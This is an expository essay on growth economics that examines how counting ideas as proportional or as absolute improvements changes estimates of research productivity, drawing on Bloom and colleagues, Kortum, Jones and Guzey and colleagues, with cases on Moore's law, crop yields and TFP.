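# Counting Ideas by Proportional Improvement: The Choice of Output Unit in Estimates of Returns to Research

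## What counts as one idea in growth economics

Growth economics studies why output per person rises over decades. Since about 1990, much of it has traced the rise to ideas, meaning designs, recipes and methods that let people get more out of the same labour and materials. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) explained that ideas need separate treatment because any number of people can use the same one at once. A manufacturer who wants to double the output of computer chips needs a second factory and a second crew, but not a second chip design. Because one good idea can help everybody, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per head.

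Economists cannot observe that stock directly, so they look for its effects, most often in total factor productivity (TFP), which is an economy's output relative to its combined labour and capital. If labour and capital together grow by 2 percent in a year and output grows by 3 percent, TFP has risen by about 1 percent, which is the growth that the inputs do not explain. TFP is one example of an output measure, A, the quantity that research improves. In narrower studies, A may be the number of transistors on a chip or the corn yield per acre.

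The input is research effort, S. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured it for the United States by dividing national investment in research and other intellectual products (including software and films) by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Wages rise with productivity, so raw spending rises even when the number of researchers stays the same. Dividing growth by raw spending would therefore show research becoming less productive even if nothing about research had changed. Dividing spending by the wage also gives less weight to less able researchers, since they earn less.

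Research productivity is the output of ideas divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues used TFP growth as the measure of output and found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in research effort, since slower TFP growth contributes a factor of less than two. The finding therefore depends heavily on the premise that growth in percent per year is the right measure of the output of ideas.

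### Percentages or amounts

That premise is a choice of unit. A proportional unit counts each equal percentage rise in A as one idea, while a level unit counts each equal absolute rise as one idea. A series of values for A gives no reason to prefer either unit. If A goes from 100 to 110 to 121, a proportional unit of 10 percent gives one idea for each step, while a level unit of 10 points gives one idea for the first step and 1.1 for the second. If A keeps growing by 10 percent a step, it reaches about 1,083 after 25 steps, and the next step counts as nearly eleven ideas in the level unit but still one in the proportional unit. Formally, the running total of ideas follows A itself in the level unit and the logarithm of A in the proportional unit.

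Bloom and colleagues called the question of units troublesome. They defined ideas, as several earlier growth models had, so that a constant flow of new ideas leads to constant exponential growth in productivity (A). Each new idea then raises incomes, on average, by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. A post on the blog The Roots of Progress gives the example of thirty researchers who each have one idea a year. If each idea adds 0.1 percent to output, output grows 3 percent a year for as long as they maintain that rate.

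They called this rule "clearly just a convenient definition" and granted that the paper might more fittingly have asked "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the title, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and wrote of "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply", as if the two came together. The concession matters because it affects what the 41-fold fall is evidence for.

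The fall in measured research productivity is evidence that steady exponential growth now takes far more researchers than it did. To treat it as evidence about ideas as well, we need a further reason to think that each idea is a fixed percentage improvement.

The post on The Roots of Progress objected that the ratio compares a rate of growth with an absolute level of investment. By that measure, if research productivity had stayed constant through a 23-fold rise in effort, an economy that began with growth of 1.5 percent a year would have ended with nearly 35 percent. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why this specification should be the benchmark. Both objections have force against the word "ideas", but less against the test that Bloom and colleagues meant to run, because a large family of growth models does assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain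 a constant growth rate, however odd the implied 35 percent growth looks.

Bloom and colleagues used an absolute unit instead of a proportional one for cancer and heart disease. They counted years of life saved per 100,000 people and divided by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. By this measure, each published cancer trial yielded more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. They reported a measure of diminishing returns for chips and crops but left it out for these diseases, saying that the units would matter.

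### The idea production function

That measure of diminishing returns comes from an equation that links research effort to progress, the idea production function:

(growth rate of A) = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

The constant θ only sets the scale. The other two parameters carry the economics.

λ (lambda) governs what happens when research effort rises at a given moment. If λ is one, twice the researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is one half, they produce only about 41 percent more, perhaps because rival teams make the same discovery twice, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues set λ at one in their main results. They argued that dividing by wages already corrects for the falling talent of extra recruits, and that another value would change the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction. The value remains open. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho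 (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit this equation, cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs.

β (beta) governs how fast proportional gains become harder as A rises. At zero they do not become harder at all. At one, a doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given research effort yields. For the American economy as a whole Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, which means that a doubling of TFP cuts the yield to about a tenth; for the density of computer chips they put it at only 0.2.

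The ratio of the two parameters, r = λ/β, measures the returns to research. If A grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must also be constant, so the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in S^λ. This requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of S, which means the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S is λ/β. In steady growth, r is therefore the number of doublings of A that come with each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3.4, r is about 0.3, and a rise in TFP of roughly 23 percent comes with each doubling of effort.

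Many papers use a second form of the equation. Multiply both sides by A, and the left-hand side becomes the absolute change in A per unit of time:

(absolute change in A) = θ · A^φ · S^λ, where φ = 1 − β

Given the same starting point and research effort, the two forms produce the same path for A. They differ in which term economists label "new ideas". In the 2004 chapter, Jones gave that label to the absolute change, a level unit. Past discoveries make each researcher more productive if φ is above zero, as if standing on the shoulders of predecessors, while a φ below zero means each discovery makes the next one harder, like fishing in a pond with a fixed stock. Thirteen years later, he and his co-authors applied the label "new ideas" to the growth rate. Jones's 2023 lecture slides, *How I Work and Other Random Points*, show the two forms side by side.

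### Constant effort or growing effort

The value of β separates two views of where long-run growth comes from. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is one, so the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of researchers, and a constant number of them sustains exponential growth forever. Romer's A is the number of product varieties, so a new idea is one more variety, which is a level unit. Growth is still exponential because a researcher with twice as many varieties to build on invents new ones twice as fast.

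This result requires φ to equal exactly one. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a review of these models, explained that if φ is one, the population grows and a fixed share of people do research, then both the number of researchers and the growth rate of incomes rise exponentially. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction and proposed a modified version of Romer's model.

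In the modified version φ is below one, so β is above zero. Economists call this class of models semi-endogenous because research still produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model usually takes as given. With λ at one, the long-run rate is n/β, where n is the population growth rate. If n is 1 percent and β is one half, A grows by 2 percent a year in the long run. If research effort stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero. When β is one, for instance, constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which is a steady flow of ideas in the level unit. Constant effort yields a steady flow in the proportional unit only when β is zero.

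A subsidy that permanently increases the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate in Romer's model, but in the semi-endogenous model it raises the level of income and speeds up growth only temporarily. The models' growth forecasts also differ. In the slides, Jones assumes that income rises with research effort to the power of one third, and puts long-run American growth at about 0.3 percent a year, compared with a historical 2 percent. The rest of the historical rate came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

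Bloom and colleagues studied single crops, chips, diseases and firms largely to test whether research productivity could be constant within each product line while the national totals suggest a collapse. Defenders of constant productivity had argued that this would happen if the number of products grew in step with the population, because each product would then have the same number of researchers as before. Of the 21 series that Bloom and colleagues summarize, 20 show research productivity falling; the exception is one of two measures for cotton. This is strong evidence against constancy within product lines, though most of the series again measure research output as percentage improvement.

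Erdil and colleagues have since applied the same equation to software such as the chess engine Stockfish, with A as the efficiency with which the program uses computation. Forecasts of AI research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, use values of r from software histories of this kind. A simple version in Jones's slides shows how β can determine whether explosive growth is possible. If machines perform a share α of research tasks, long-run growth becomes n/(β − α), and growth has no finite limit once α reaches β. Since a share cannot exceed one, a β above one rules out such an explosion in this model, and a β below one leaves it possible. Yet every estimate of β depends on a particular choice of A. Erdil and colleagues note that, given a series X for efficiency in some field, it may be unclear whether X, its logarithm or its exponential should serve as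 A. They would pick the version that should grow exponentially when research inputs do, which makes the proportional convention a rule for choosing what to measure.

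## Why an idea might multiply productivity rather than add to it

To explain why an improvement should raise productivity by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, growth theorists start from a description of how research produces a better product or technique. One family of models assumes the percentage. In the others, whether improvements are proportional depends on how common very good techniques are among those not yet discovered, and on how fast researchers can search through them.

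### Quality ladders

Bloom and colleagues took their proportional unit partly from what economists call quality ladder models. The standard examples are a 1991 model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and the one in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt 1990), which was published in final form in 1992.

In a quality ladder, each product has a current best version, and firms do research to try to replace it. Success is random, but more researchers make it more likely. Every success multiplies the product's quality by the same factor, γ (gamma), and the successful firm takes the market from the previous leader. After n successes, quality is γ^n times its starting level. If γ is 1.1, a product needs a little over seven innovations to double in quality, and the same number to double again.

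The growth rate is then the number of innovations per year times the logarithm of γ. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift. Its average rise per period is constant and depends on the size and likelihood of innovations, but the actual rise varies randomly. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of innovations, this is the idea production function with β = 0 and λ = 1.

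The model assumes that each innovation improves quality by the same percentage. Theorists have a good reason to assume this, because it keeps the reward for innovating the same at every level of quality. A leader whose product is 10 percent better than its rival's can charge about 10 percent more before customers switch, whether the product is crude or advanced. If each innovation instead added a fixed amount of quality, the leader's percentage advantage would shrink as quality rose, and so would the reward for innovating. Assuming a constant percentage makes the model easier to solve, but that isn't evidence that engines or drugs improve this way.

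A ladder model with β = 0 also assumes that a researcher's chance of success stays the same however much the product has already improved. Ideas could be proportional improvements even if this assumption were false. If each innovation were a 10 percent improvement but researchers became less likely to find one, steady growth would take more and more researchers.

### Searching for a better technique

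In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum built a model with that combination and derived the size of an innovation instead of fixing it in advance. He had worked through the steps in an earlier paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994).

The model treats research as a search through a pool of possible techniques for each product. Nearly all of these techniques are undiscovered, and each has its own productivity. An idea is one random draw from the pool. Each researcher has ideas at a constant rate, so the total number of draws, K, rises with accumulated research effort. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so a draw matters only if it beats every earlier one. In the 1994 version, the pool never changes and nobody forgets a technique, so the best one never gets worse, but improvements become rarer.

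The Kth draw has a 1 in K chance of setting a record, because each of the first K draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in K draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is close to the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. This holds for any continuous distribution of productivity. If research effort grows at 4 percent a year, K eventually does too, and the average product gets a new best technique about once every 25 years. Kortum used this result to reconcile a growing research workforce with the roughly flat patent counts that had prompted his work.

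Symmetry determines how often records occur, while their size depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of a draw exceeding a given level falls as that level rises.

Suppose that the chance of a draw above x is x^(−α), for any x above one. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and α (here the exponent of the tail, not a share of automated tasks) measures how scarce outstanding draws are. With α at 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Now let the current best be x, and ask how likely a new record is to beat it by a factor of at least y:

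(xy)^(−α) / x^(−α) = y^(−α)

The likely size of a proportional improvement does not depend on the current best, so a record is as likely to bring a 50 percent improvement when the best technique is at 10 as when it is at 10,000. The lecture note *Innovation as a search process* gives the average improvement as 1/(α − 1) for any α above one. With α at 3, a record is on average 50 percent better than the technique it replaces.

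We can now find the path of productivity. After K draws, the best is typically at the level that about one draw in K exceeds. Setting A^(−α) equal to 1/K gives A proportional to K^(1/α), so that

(growth rate of A) = (1/α) · (growth rate of K)

New draws arrive in proportion to research effort, so the growth rate of K is proportional to S/K. Replacing K with A^α gives

(growth rate of A) = constant · A^(−α) · S

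This is the idea production function with β = α, λ = 1 and r = 1/α. Each record raises A by a constant percentage on average, but percentage growth becomes harder as A rises because records become rarer.

Kortum also proved the converse, that if the pool does not change and the percentage size of a record has the same distribution at every level of technology, the pool must be Pareto. He then adopted the Pareto distribution because productivity had grown exponentially while patenting stayed flat. That weakens the model as an independent argument for the proportional unit, because percentage steps follow from the Pareto tail, and the main reason to believe in that tail is steady percentage growth.

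One way to test the model is to estimate α by different methods and compare the results. Since β equals α in this model, the economy-wide estimate by Bloom and colleagues would put α a little above 3. Kortum noted that econometric estimates of how much productivity rises with the stock of past research were generally below 0.1, which would put α above 10. The estimates differ partly because they attribute different shares of growth to research. When Kortum set the parameters to match the growth of both research employment and productivity, the model overpredicted the share of the workforce doing research. With the lower econometric estimates, it could match the actual share, but industrial research then explained only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

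### Thin tails and the records example

Many familiar distributions, such as the exponential, have thinner tails than the Pareto. In the exponential distribution, a draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), in suitable units. If a draw beats the current best, x, it does so by at least y with probability e^(−(x+y)) / e^(−x), which is e^(−y). The current best cancels again, but y is now an amount added to it. Each record therefore adds the same absolute amount on average, and Kortum noted that only the exponential distribution has this property.

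The best of K draws now rises with the logarithm of K. If draws grow exponentially, productivity grows linearly and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. No constant β describes this, because the β that fits at any moment is about 1 + A in these units. It rises from about 8 after a thousand draws to about 15 after a million.

If the distribution of productivity has a maximum, however, gains shrink toward zero in both absolute and proportional terms, as they must for any technology close to a physical limit. Suppose productivity is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. After K draws, the gap between the best draw and the maximum is about 1/K, and a new record closes half of that gap on average.

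These cases differ widely when the number of draws rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, even though the expected number of new records is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, under every distribution in the table. The other figures use the approximate growth of the best draw when K is large.

| Distribution of techniques | Best of K draws grows like | Change in the best as K goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | What an average record adds |
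|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2 | K^(1/2) | rises about 32-fold | a constant percentage |
| Exponential | log K | doubles | a constant amount |
| Normal | (log K)^(1/2) | rises about 1.4-fold | a shrinking amount |
| Uniform, from zero to one | 1 − 1/K | rises about 0.1 percent | half the remaining gap |

In the Pareto row, each record improves on the previous best by a simple average of 100 percent, but a few enormous records pull that average up. The geometric average, which accounts for compounding, is about 65 percent, and 6.9 improvements of that size multiply the best by 32. In the exponential row, 6.9 records of one unit each raise the best from about 6.9 to about 13.8.

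A list of records with dates but no measure of quality can't be used to tell which row a technology belongs to, because the count follows the logarithm of K in every row. With a Pareto tail, the logarithm of K is proportional to the logarithm of A, so counting records amounts to using the proportional unit. With an exponential tail, the logarithm of K is proportional to A, so counting records amounts to using the level unit. With a normal tail, the logarithm of K follows the square of A, so the count matches neither unit. We need to measure A separately to find out how much a record raises it.

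### When the pool improves with the frontier

In all these results, the pool stays fixed while the best technique improves. Growth with a constant number of researchers therefore slows toward zero even in a Pareto pool, as it does whenever β is above zero. If α is 2, each doubling of the best technique cuts the frequency of new records to a quarter.

*Innovation as a search process* attributes this to researchers searching the same pool even as the state of the art advances. In practice, people learn from recent advances where to look. Kortum's published model allows for this by letting research improve the pool. The lecture note has a simpler version in which the worst technique a researcher might draw stays at a fixed fraction of the current best. A constant number of researchers then produces records at a constant rate, and the average record is still a 1/(α − 1) improvement, so growth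 is exponential and β is zero instead of α. If the worst technique improves by half a percent for every one percent improvement in the best, β is half of α.

The same device removes the need for a Pareto tail. Suppose an engineer always starts from the best existing engine and tries a modification that makes it anywhere from 20 percent worse to 5 percent better. No modification can gain more than 5 percent, so the distribution of outcomes has no Pareto tail. If all outcomes in that range are equally likely, successful modifications still gain 2.5 percent on average at every stage, because the range is always relative to the best engine so far.

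Probably the most intuitive case for the proportional unit is that many improvements act on what already exists. A change that cuts fuel use by a tenth does so whether the engine is good or bad. But this reasoning depends on the possible percentage gains not shrinking over time. If engineers use up the 5 percent modifications and have only 1 percent ones left, each idea still multiplies productivity, but by less than before.

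### Recombining old ideas

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, looked for a way to get exponential growth without either a moving pool or a Pareto tail. He was uneasy about assuming the tail because economists usually explain Pareto distributions of city sizes, firm sizes and incomes as results of exponential growth, so assuming one to explain growth is awkward. He also thought the search model left out the important fact that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, metallurgy and the wine press.

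Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) modelled research as the reworking of old ideas into new ones, like an agricultural station that cross-pollinates plant varieties. The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example of this kind of process in which 1 percent of all pairs of ideas prove useful. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield about 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61 ideas. The stock grows roughly exponentially for about five rounds and much faster after that.

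Real economies have not exploded in this way, so something else must limit their growth. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit is people's ability to process abundant potential ideas into usable form. Jones pointed out that combinations then have almost no effect on the growth rate, because there are always more of them than anyone can use.

His own model combines recombination with search. Researchers have N ingredients, and a recipe either includes or leaves out each one, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and producers use the best recipe. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and twenty give 1,048,576, almost the same increase as in the records example. If the distribution has an exponential tail, the best recipe's productivity therefore doubles when the number of ingredients doubles. With forty ingredients there are about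 a trillion recipes, and the best recipe's productivity has doubled again.

The best of 2^N draws from an exponential tail is proportional to N, because the logarithm of 2^N is N times a constant. If the number of ingredients, N, grows at 2 percent a year, productivity does too. The tail thins exponentially, but the number of draws rises fast enough to offset this. With a normal distribution, the best draw grows like the square root of N, so productivity grows at 1 percent a year.

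Not all thin-tailed distributions give this result. Jones showed that the chance of a draw above x must fall roughly like e raised to minus some power of x, a condition that the exponential and normal distributions meet. The lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of productivity is normal, has a slightly too thick tail, so growth accelerates without limit. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has too thin a tail, and productivity rises only linearly. The model therefore replaces the Pareto assumption with a weaker one that many common distributions satisfy, but the tail must still match the speed of search.

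In this model, the number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so it is proportional to N. With an exponential tail, each record adds a constant amount to productivity. Productivity still grows by a constant percentage because the yearly number of records grows exponentially. An economy can therefore grow exponentially even when each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, so steady percentage growth alone does not justify counting ideas by proportional improvement.

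In the simplest version, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year. The number of records per researcher is constant, but percentage growth per researcher falls as productivity rises. In the idea production function, this version has λ = 1, with β = 1 for an exponential tail and β = 2 for a normal one. A fixed Pareto pool gives an equation of the same form, so an estimated β of 2 could come from a Pareto tail with α = 2, where ideas are percentage improvements, or from combinatorial search of a normal tail, where even the absolute gain from each idea shrinks.

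The most doubtful premise concerns how quickly researchers can evaluate recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million recipes, and going from 40 to 41 adds about a trillion, yet the researchers who add the later ingredient must still find the best recipe. Jones answered that bad recipes take almost no time to reject. He repeated a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and compared researchers to chess grandmasters, who quickly find strong moves among a vast number of possible lines. On this view, only the promising recipes take time, and each researcher has a constant number of them to evaluate.

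That is plausible for obvious failures but much less so for recipes that need a clinical trial or a prototype. If each researcher could evaluate only a fixed number of recipes a year, the number of draws would grow no faster than accumulated research effort, and a thin tail would again give straight-line growth. The model also treats recipes as independent draws, but two that share nearly all their ingredients will often perform alike, so there are fewer separate chances of a record than the model assumes. Jones expected the result to hold if the similarity between recipes fades quickly enough, but left that case for later work.

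### Evidence about the tail

Almost all the evidence about the tail is indirect, because it comes from techniques that succeeded, while the distribution also includes those that researchers tried and rejected. Kortum cited a 1965 study in which Frederic Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to the values of patents. Kortum pointed out that these were private values, meaning what a patent earns for its owner, whereas his model requires a Pareto distribution of technical improvements. In his model, a patent's value also depends on the size of the market and on how soon a better technique replaces it, so patent values could follow a Pareto distribution even if technical improvements do not.

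If productivity grows steadily while the yearly number of records (ideas that improve on the best existing technique) rises, each record must raise productivity by a shrinking percentage, which suggests a tail thinner than the Pareto. Jones argued that this has happened, citing later patent counts, which appear to have risen considerably. He added that academic publications had grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database, a five- to ninefold increase overall. Publications are weak evidence, because a paper need not improve on the best existing technique, and researchers may have started to split the same findings among more papers. Jones conceded that the field has no solid measure of innovation.

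Differences between firms and products favour a thicker tail. With a Pareto tail, the percentage gaps between the best techniques for different products stay stable over time, and so does the markup that a leader can charge over its cost. With an exponential tail, the best technique beats the second best by a constant amount on average, so the percentage gap shrinks as productivity rises. Markups would fall toward zero, and the profit from innovating would fall with them. Jones acknowledged that this does not match the facts about markups and productivity, and took this as a sign that thin-tailed models need another explanation for why firms differ. The mismatch counts against those models until someone supplies that explanation.

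Data on firm size also fit poorly with the idea that differences fade as technology advances. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (2026) documents that the upper tail of the firm size distribution becomes thicker as economies develop. But firms also grow by copying one another's ideas, so firm size is at best loosely connected to the distribution of new techniques. The Pareto tail also helps to explain other patterns. In *Production Functions and Technical Change*, it leads to the production function that economists most often use for whole economies, and to technical progress that in the long run acts as if it multiplied the number of workers. That makes the assumption useful, though other mechanisms might produce the same patterns.

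Jones found a thick-tailed distribution that would let a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth, as in Romer's model, while drawing ideas from a fixed pool. It requires the logarithm of productivity to have a Pareto distribution with an exponent of one. Records would become ever rarer, and each would typically bring a larger percentage gain than the last. This tail is too thick to be credible, because firms would then differ in size far more than they do. Jones offered the case only to illustrate his method.

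There is better evidence for recombination than for any particular tail. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas which found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. These figures show that inventors combine existing technologies, but they don't show how much each combination adds or whether recombination speeds up growth. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, raises the possibility that recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress.

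The growth record doesn't show which of these accounts is right either. Steady percentage growth is consistent with a growing number of researchers searching a Pareto tail at an ordinary pace or a thin tail combinatorially. If productivity has instead grown by constant amounts, as some economists argue, an exponential tail searched at an ordinary pace would be enough to explain it.

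## When proportional and level units disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find

Ideas are getting harder to find if research productivity is falling, and for some technologies it falls in one unit while it rises in the other. Dividing the idea production function by research effort, S, shows when this happens. With λ at one, research productivity in the proportional unit is

(growth rate of A) / S = θ · A^(−β)

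and in the level unit it is

(absolute change in A) / S = θ · A^(1 − β)

As A rises, research productivity falls in the proportional unit if β is above zero, but in the level unit only if β is above one. When β is between zero and one, the same data therefore show ideas getting harder to find in the proportional unit and easier to find in the level unit. For example, if β is one half and A quadruples, each researcher produces half as much percentage growth as before but twice the absolute gain.

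When λ is one and β is between zero and one, r, the returns to research, is above one. In steady growth, A doubles more than once each time research effort doubles. The yearly absolute gain in A grows faster than the number of researchers, while the yearly percentage gain stays the same even as the number of researchers grows.

We can also check whether a change of unit reverses a decline without estimating β. Research productivity in the level unit equals A times research productivity in the proportional unit, whatever the idea production function. Switching from the proportional unit to the level unit can therefore reverse a decline only if A has risen by a larger factor than research productivity has fallen. For example, if A has tripled while research productivity in the proportional unit has fallen 12-fold, research productivity in the level unit has still fallen fourfold.

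### Which estimates fall in the disputed range

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated β for 14 series by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A. For computer chips, this is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. Adding the growth rate of A to the change in research productivity converts their figures to the level unit. The table shows the results for nine of the series.

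| Output measure | β | Yearly change in research productivity, proportional unit | Yearly change, level unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 3.4 | −5.3% | −3.7% |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | −6.8% | +28% |
| Corn yield (steeper of two estimates) | 7.2 | −9.9% | −8.5% |
| Wheat yield (gentler of two estimates) | 3.7 | −3.3% | −2.4% |
| Cotton yield (the estimate that rises) | −0.9 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
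| Firms, sales | 1.1 | −11.1% | −1.0% |
| Firms, stock-market value | 0.9 | −9.2% | +1.0% |
| Firms, employment | 1.8 | −14.5% | −6.4% |
| Firms, sales per employee | 1.1 | −4.5% | −0.4% |

Of the 14 series, 11 have a β above one, so ideas are getting harder to find in both units. One of the two cotton estimates has a negative β, so ideas are getting easier to find in both. The answer depends on the unit only for transistors and the stock-market value of firms.

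The firm figures are too close to the boundary to show whether ideas are getting harder to find in the level unit. They come from publicly traded American companies over three decades, and the baseline sample leaves out decades in which a firm's output shrank. When Bloom and colleagues varied such rules, the fall in research productivity for sales ranged from 6-fold to 18-fold. As a check on their main results, they also set λ to three quarters, which would lower β for sales to about 0.9 and put sales too in the range where the two units disagree. The safest reading is that a given research effort has produced roughly the same absolute increase in firms' sales from one decade to the next, and a shrinking percentage increase.

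### Moore's law

Transistors are a much clearer case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treated this as constant growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 and found that research effort had risen 18-fold. Measured in proportional units, the flow of ideas was constant, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

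Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, repeated the calculation in the level unit, transistors per year. By their figures, the number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity measured this way rose 64,197-fold, instead of falling 18-fold as it does in the proportional unit.

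In either unit, the way one counts research effort affects how much research productivity changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Bloom and colleagues counted semiconductor research in several ways, and their estimates of the fall in research productivity ranged from 8-fold, when they weighted each firm's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, to 352-fold, when they applied the same weights to Intel and AMD alone. In the level unit, these falls become rises of about 144,000-fold and 3,300-fold, respectively.

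It would be a mistake to conclude from such numbers that chip research became thousands of times easier. We can compare the actual record with what would have happened if research productivity had stayed at its 1971 value in each unit:

- If each researcher had gone on adding the same number of transistors a year, the count would have risen less than a hundredfold by 2014.
- If each researcher had gone on adding the same percentage, growth would have accelerated to 18 times its original rate, and the count would have multiplied by a number more than 35 digits long.

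The actual rise was about a millionfold. That is far more than chip researchers would have achieved with constant absolute gains, and far less than they would have achieved with constant percentage gains. A β between zero and one describes this intermediate result.

Guzey and colleagues consider several relationships between ideas and transistors reasonable before anyone has studied the industry, but there is some physical reason to favour the proportional one. If engineers make every transistor a tenth shorter and a tenth narrower, nearly a quarter more of them fit in the same area, however many there were before. An idea that always adds 1,000 transistors is harder to picture. By Guzey and colleagues' counts, it would have been a 29 percent improvement on a chip from 1973, with 3,500 transistors, and less than a 1 percent improvement on one from 1982, with 134,000. This makes the 64,197-fold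 rise look more like a product of the unit than a discovery about chip research, though it doesn't show that each new idea shrank transistors by as much as the last.

The β for chips also helps explain why firms keep investing heavily in semiconductors even though research productivity has fallen faster there than in the economy as a whole, which puzzled Bloom and colleagues. They noted that semiconductors have the lowest positive β in their table, so a given percentage improvement makes the next one only slightly harder. Research productivity fell quickly because A grew so fast, which happened because research effort rose enormously. They thought effort probably rose because so many industries wanted better chips.

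Guzey and colleagues also tried to reverse the finding for chips without changing the unit. They started from the 8-fold estimate and added three assumptions: half of the remaining research went into other products, such as sensors and solar cells; the loss of talent to software left the average semiconductor researcher a quarter as productive; and ageing firms made research twice as hard. Together with the 8-fold estimate, these assumptions turn the 18-fold fall into a twofold rise. The three assumptions are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their exercise shows that the size of the fall is uncertain, but even these generous assumptions shift the estimate only 36-fold, while changing the unit shifts it more than a millionfold.

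### The economy as a whole

The unit matters much less for the American economy, because TFP has grown far more slowly than chip density. Rising research effort accounts for part of the 41-fold fall, and Guzey and colleagues trace the rest to a drop in TFP growth, from 1.82 percent a year in the 1930s to 1.01 percent in 2000–2014.

TFP grew about 1.5 percent a year on average over that period, so it roughly tripled. Research productivity measured in the level unit therefore fell about 14-fold. For there to be no fall, TFP would have had to rise 41-fold, which would take about 250 years at 1.5 percent a year. If each researcher had kept adding the same absolute amount to TFP as in the 1930s, TFP would have risen about tenfold instead of threefold.

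A critic could choose another unit, in which each idea adds less in absolute terms as the economy advances. For research productivity to be constant in that unit, an idea in the 2000s would have to add about a fourteenth of what an idea added in the 1930s. The data don't rule this out, but then the value of ideas would have declined instead of their number, and the conclusion about what research does for productivity would be the same.

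Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation altogether. That objection, if correct, undermines the 41-fold and the 14-fold figures equally.

### Mixed units in the case studies

Their main complaint about units is that Bloom and colleagues did not use the same one throughout. For health gains, Bloom's team switched from percentages to years of life, arguing that life expectancy had risen by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. For drugs, they counted each new molecular entity, a drug with a new active ingredient, as one idea.

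Crop yields had also risen in roughly straight lines, but Bloom and colleagues still measured their growth in percentages. Guzey and colleagues read American TFP since 1950 as a straight line too, which would make transistors the only one of the four main output measures that grew exponentially. They add that life expectancy wasn't really a straight line, since it rose by 0.38 years per year from 1900 to 1949 and by only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010.

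They concluded from this that nobody can compare the case studies or say that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere", and that a researcher who is free to choose the unit for each case can get any result. They also argued that choosing a unit to fit the historical trend makes the measured flow of ideas constant by design, so only the number of researchers affects the answer.

The inconsistency in units has little effect on the main finding. Converting the health and drug series to the proportional unit would mean dividing each year's gain by a rising total, so research productivity would fall by more than Bloom and colleagues reported. All 20 of the declining series in their summary would still decline if every series used the proportional unit. If every series used the level unit instead, 18 of the 21 would decline. Transistors, the paper's most famous example, and stock-market value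 would become two more exceptions to its claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere".

The choice of unit makes little difference for life expectancy. Starting from 72 years and rising by 0.18 years per year, life expectancy grows only about 8 percent in three decades, so gains in years and gains in percent follow almost the same path. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the productivity of medical research fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006 when gains are measured in percent. With gains measured in years, the same figures give a fall of about 1.8-fold.

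They get a 1.2-fold rise only with a third unit, in which each further year of life takes more ideas than the last. They argue that the risk of dying climbs ever more steeply with age, so an extra year should be harder to gain when people already live long. That may well be true, but anyone who wants to know whether longer lives are getting harder to achieve would conclude from it that they are.

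A different inconsistency in the health figures probably matters more. Bloom and colleagues used death rates among people who already had the disease for cancer, but death rates in the whole population for heart disease. Suppose 10 percent fewer people developed each disease and patients died at the same rate as before. Heart research would get credit for the lives saved, while cancer research would get none.

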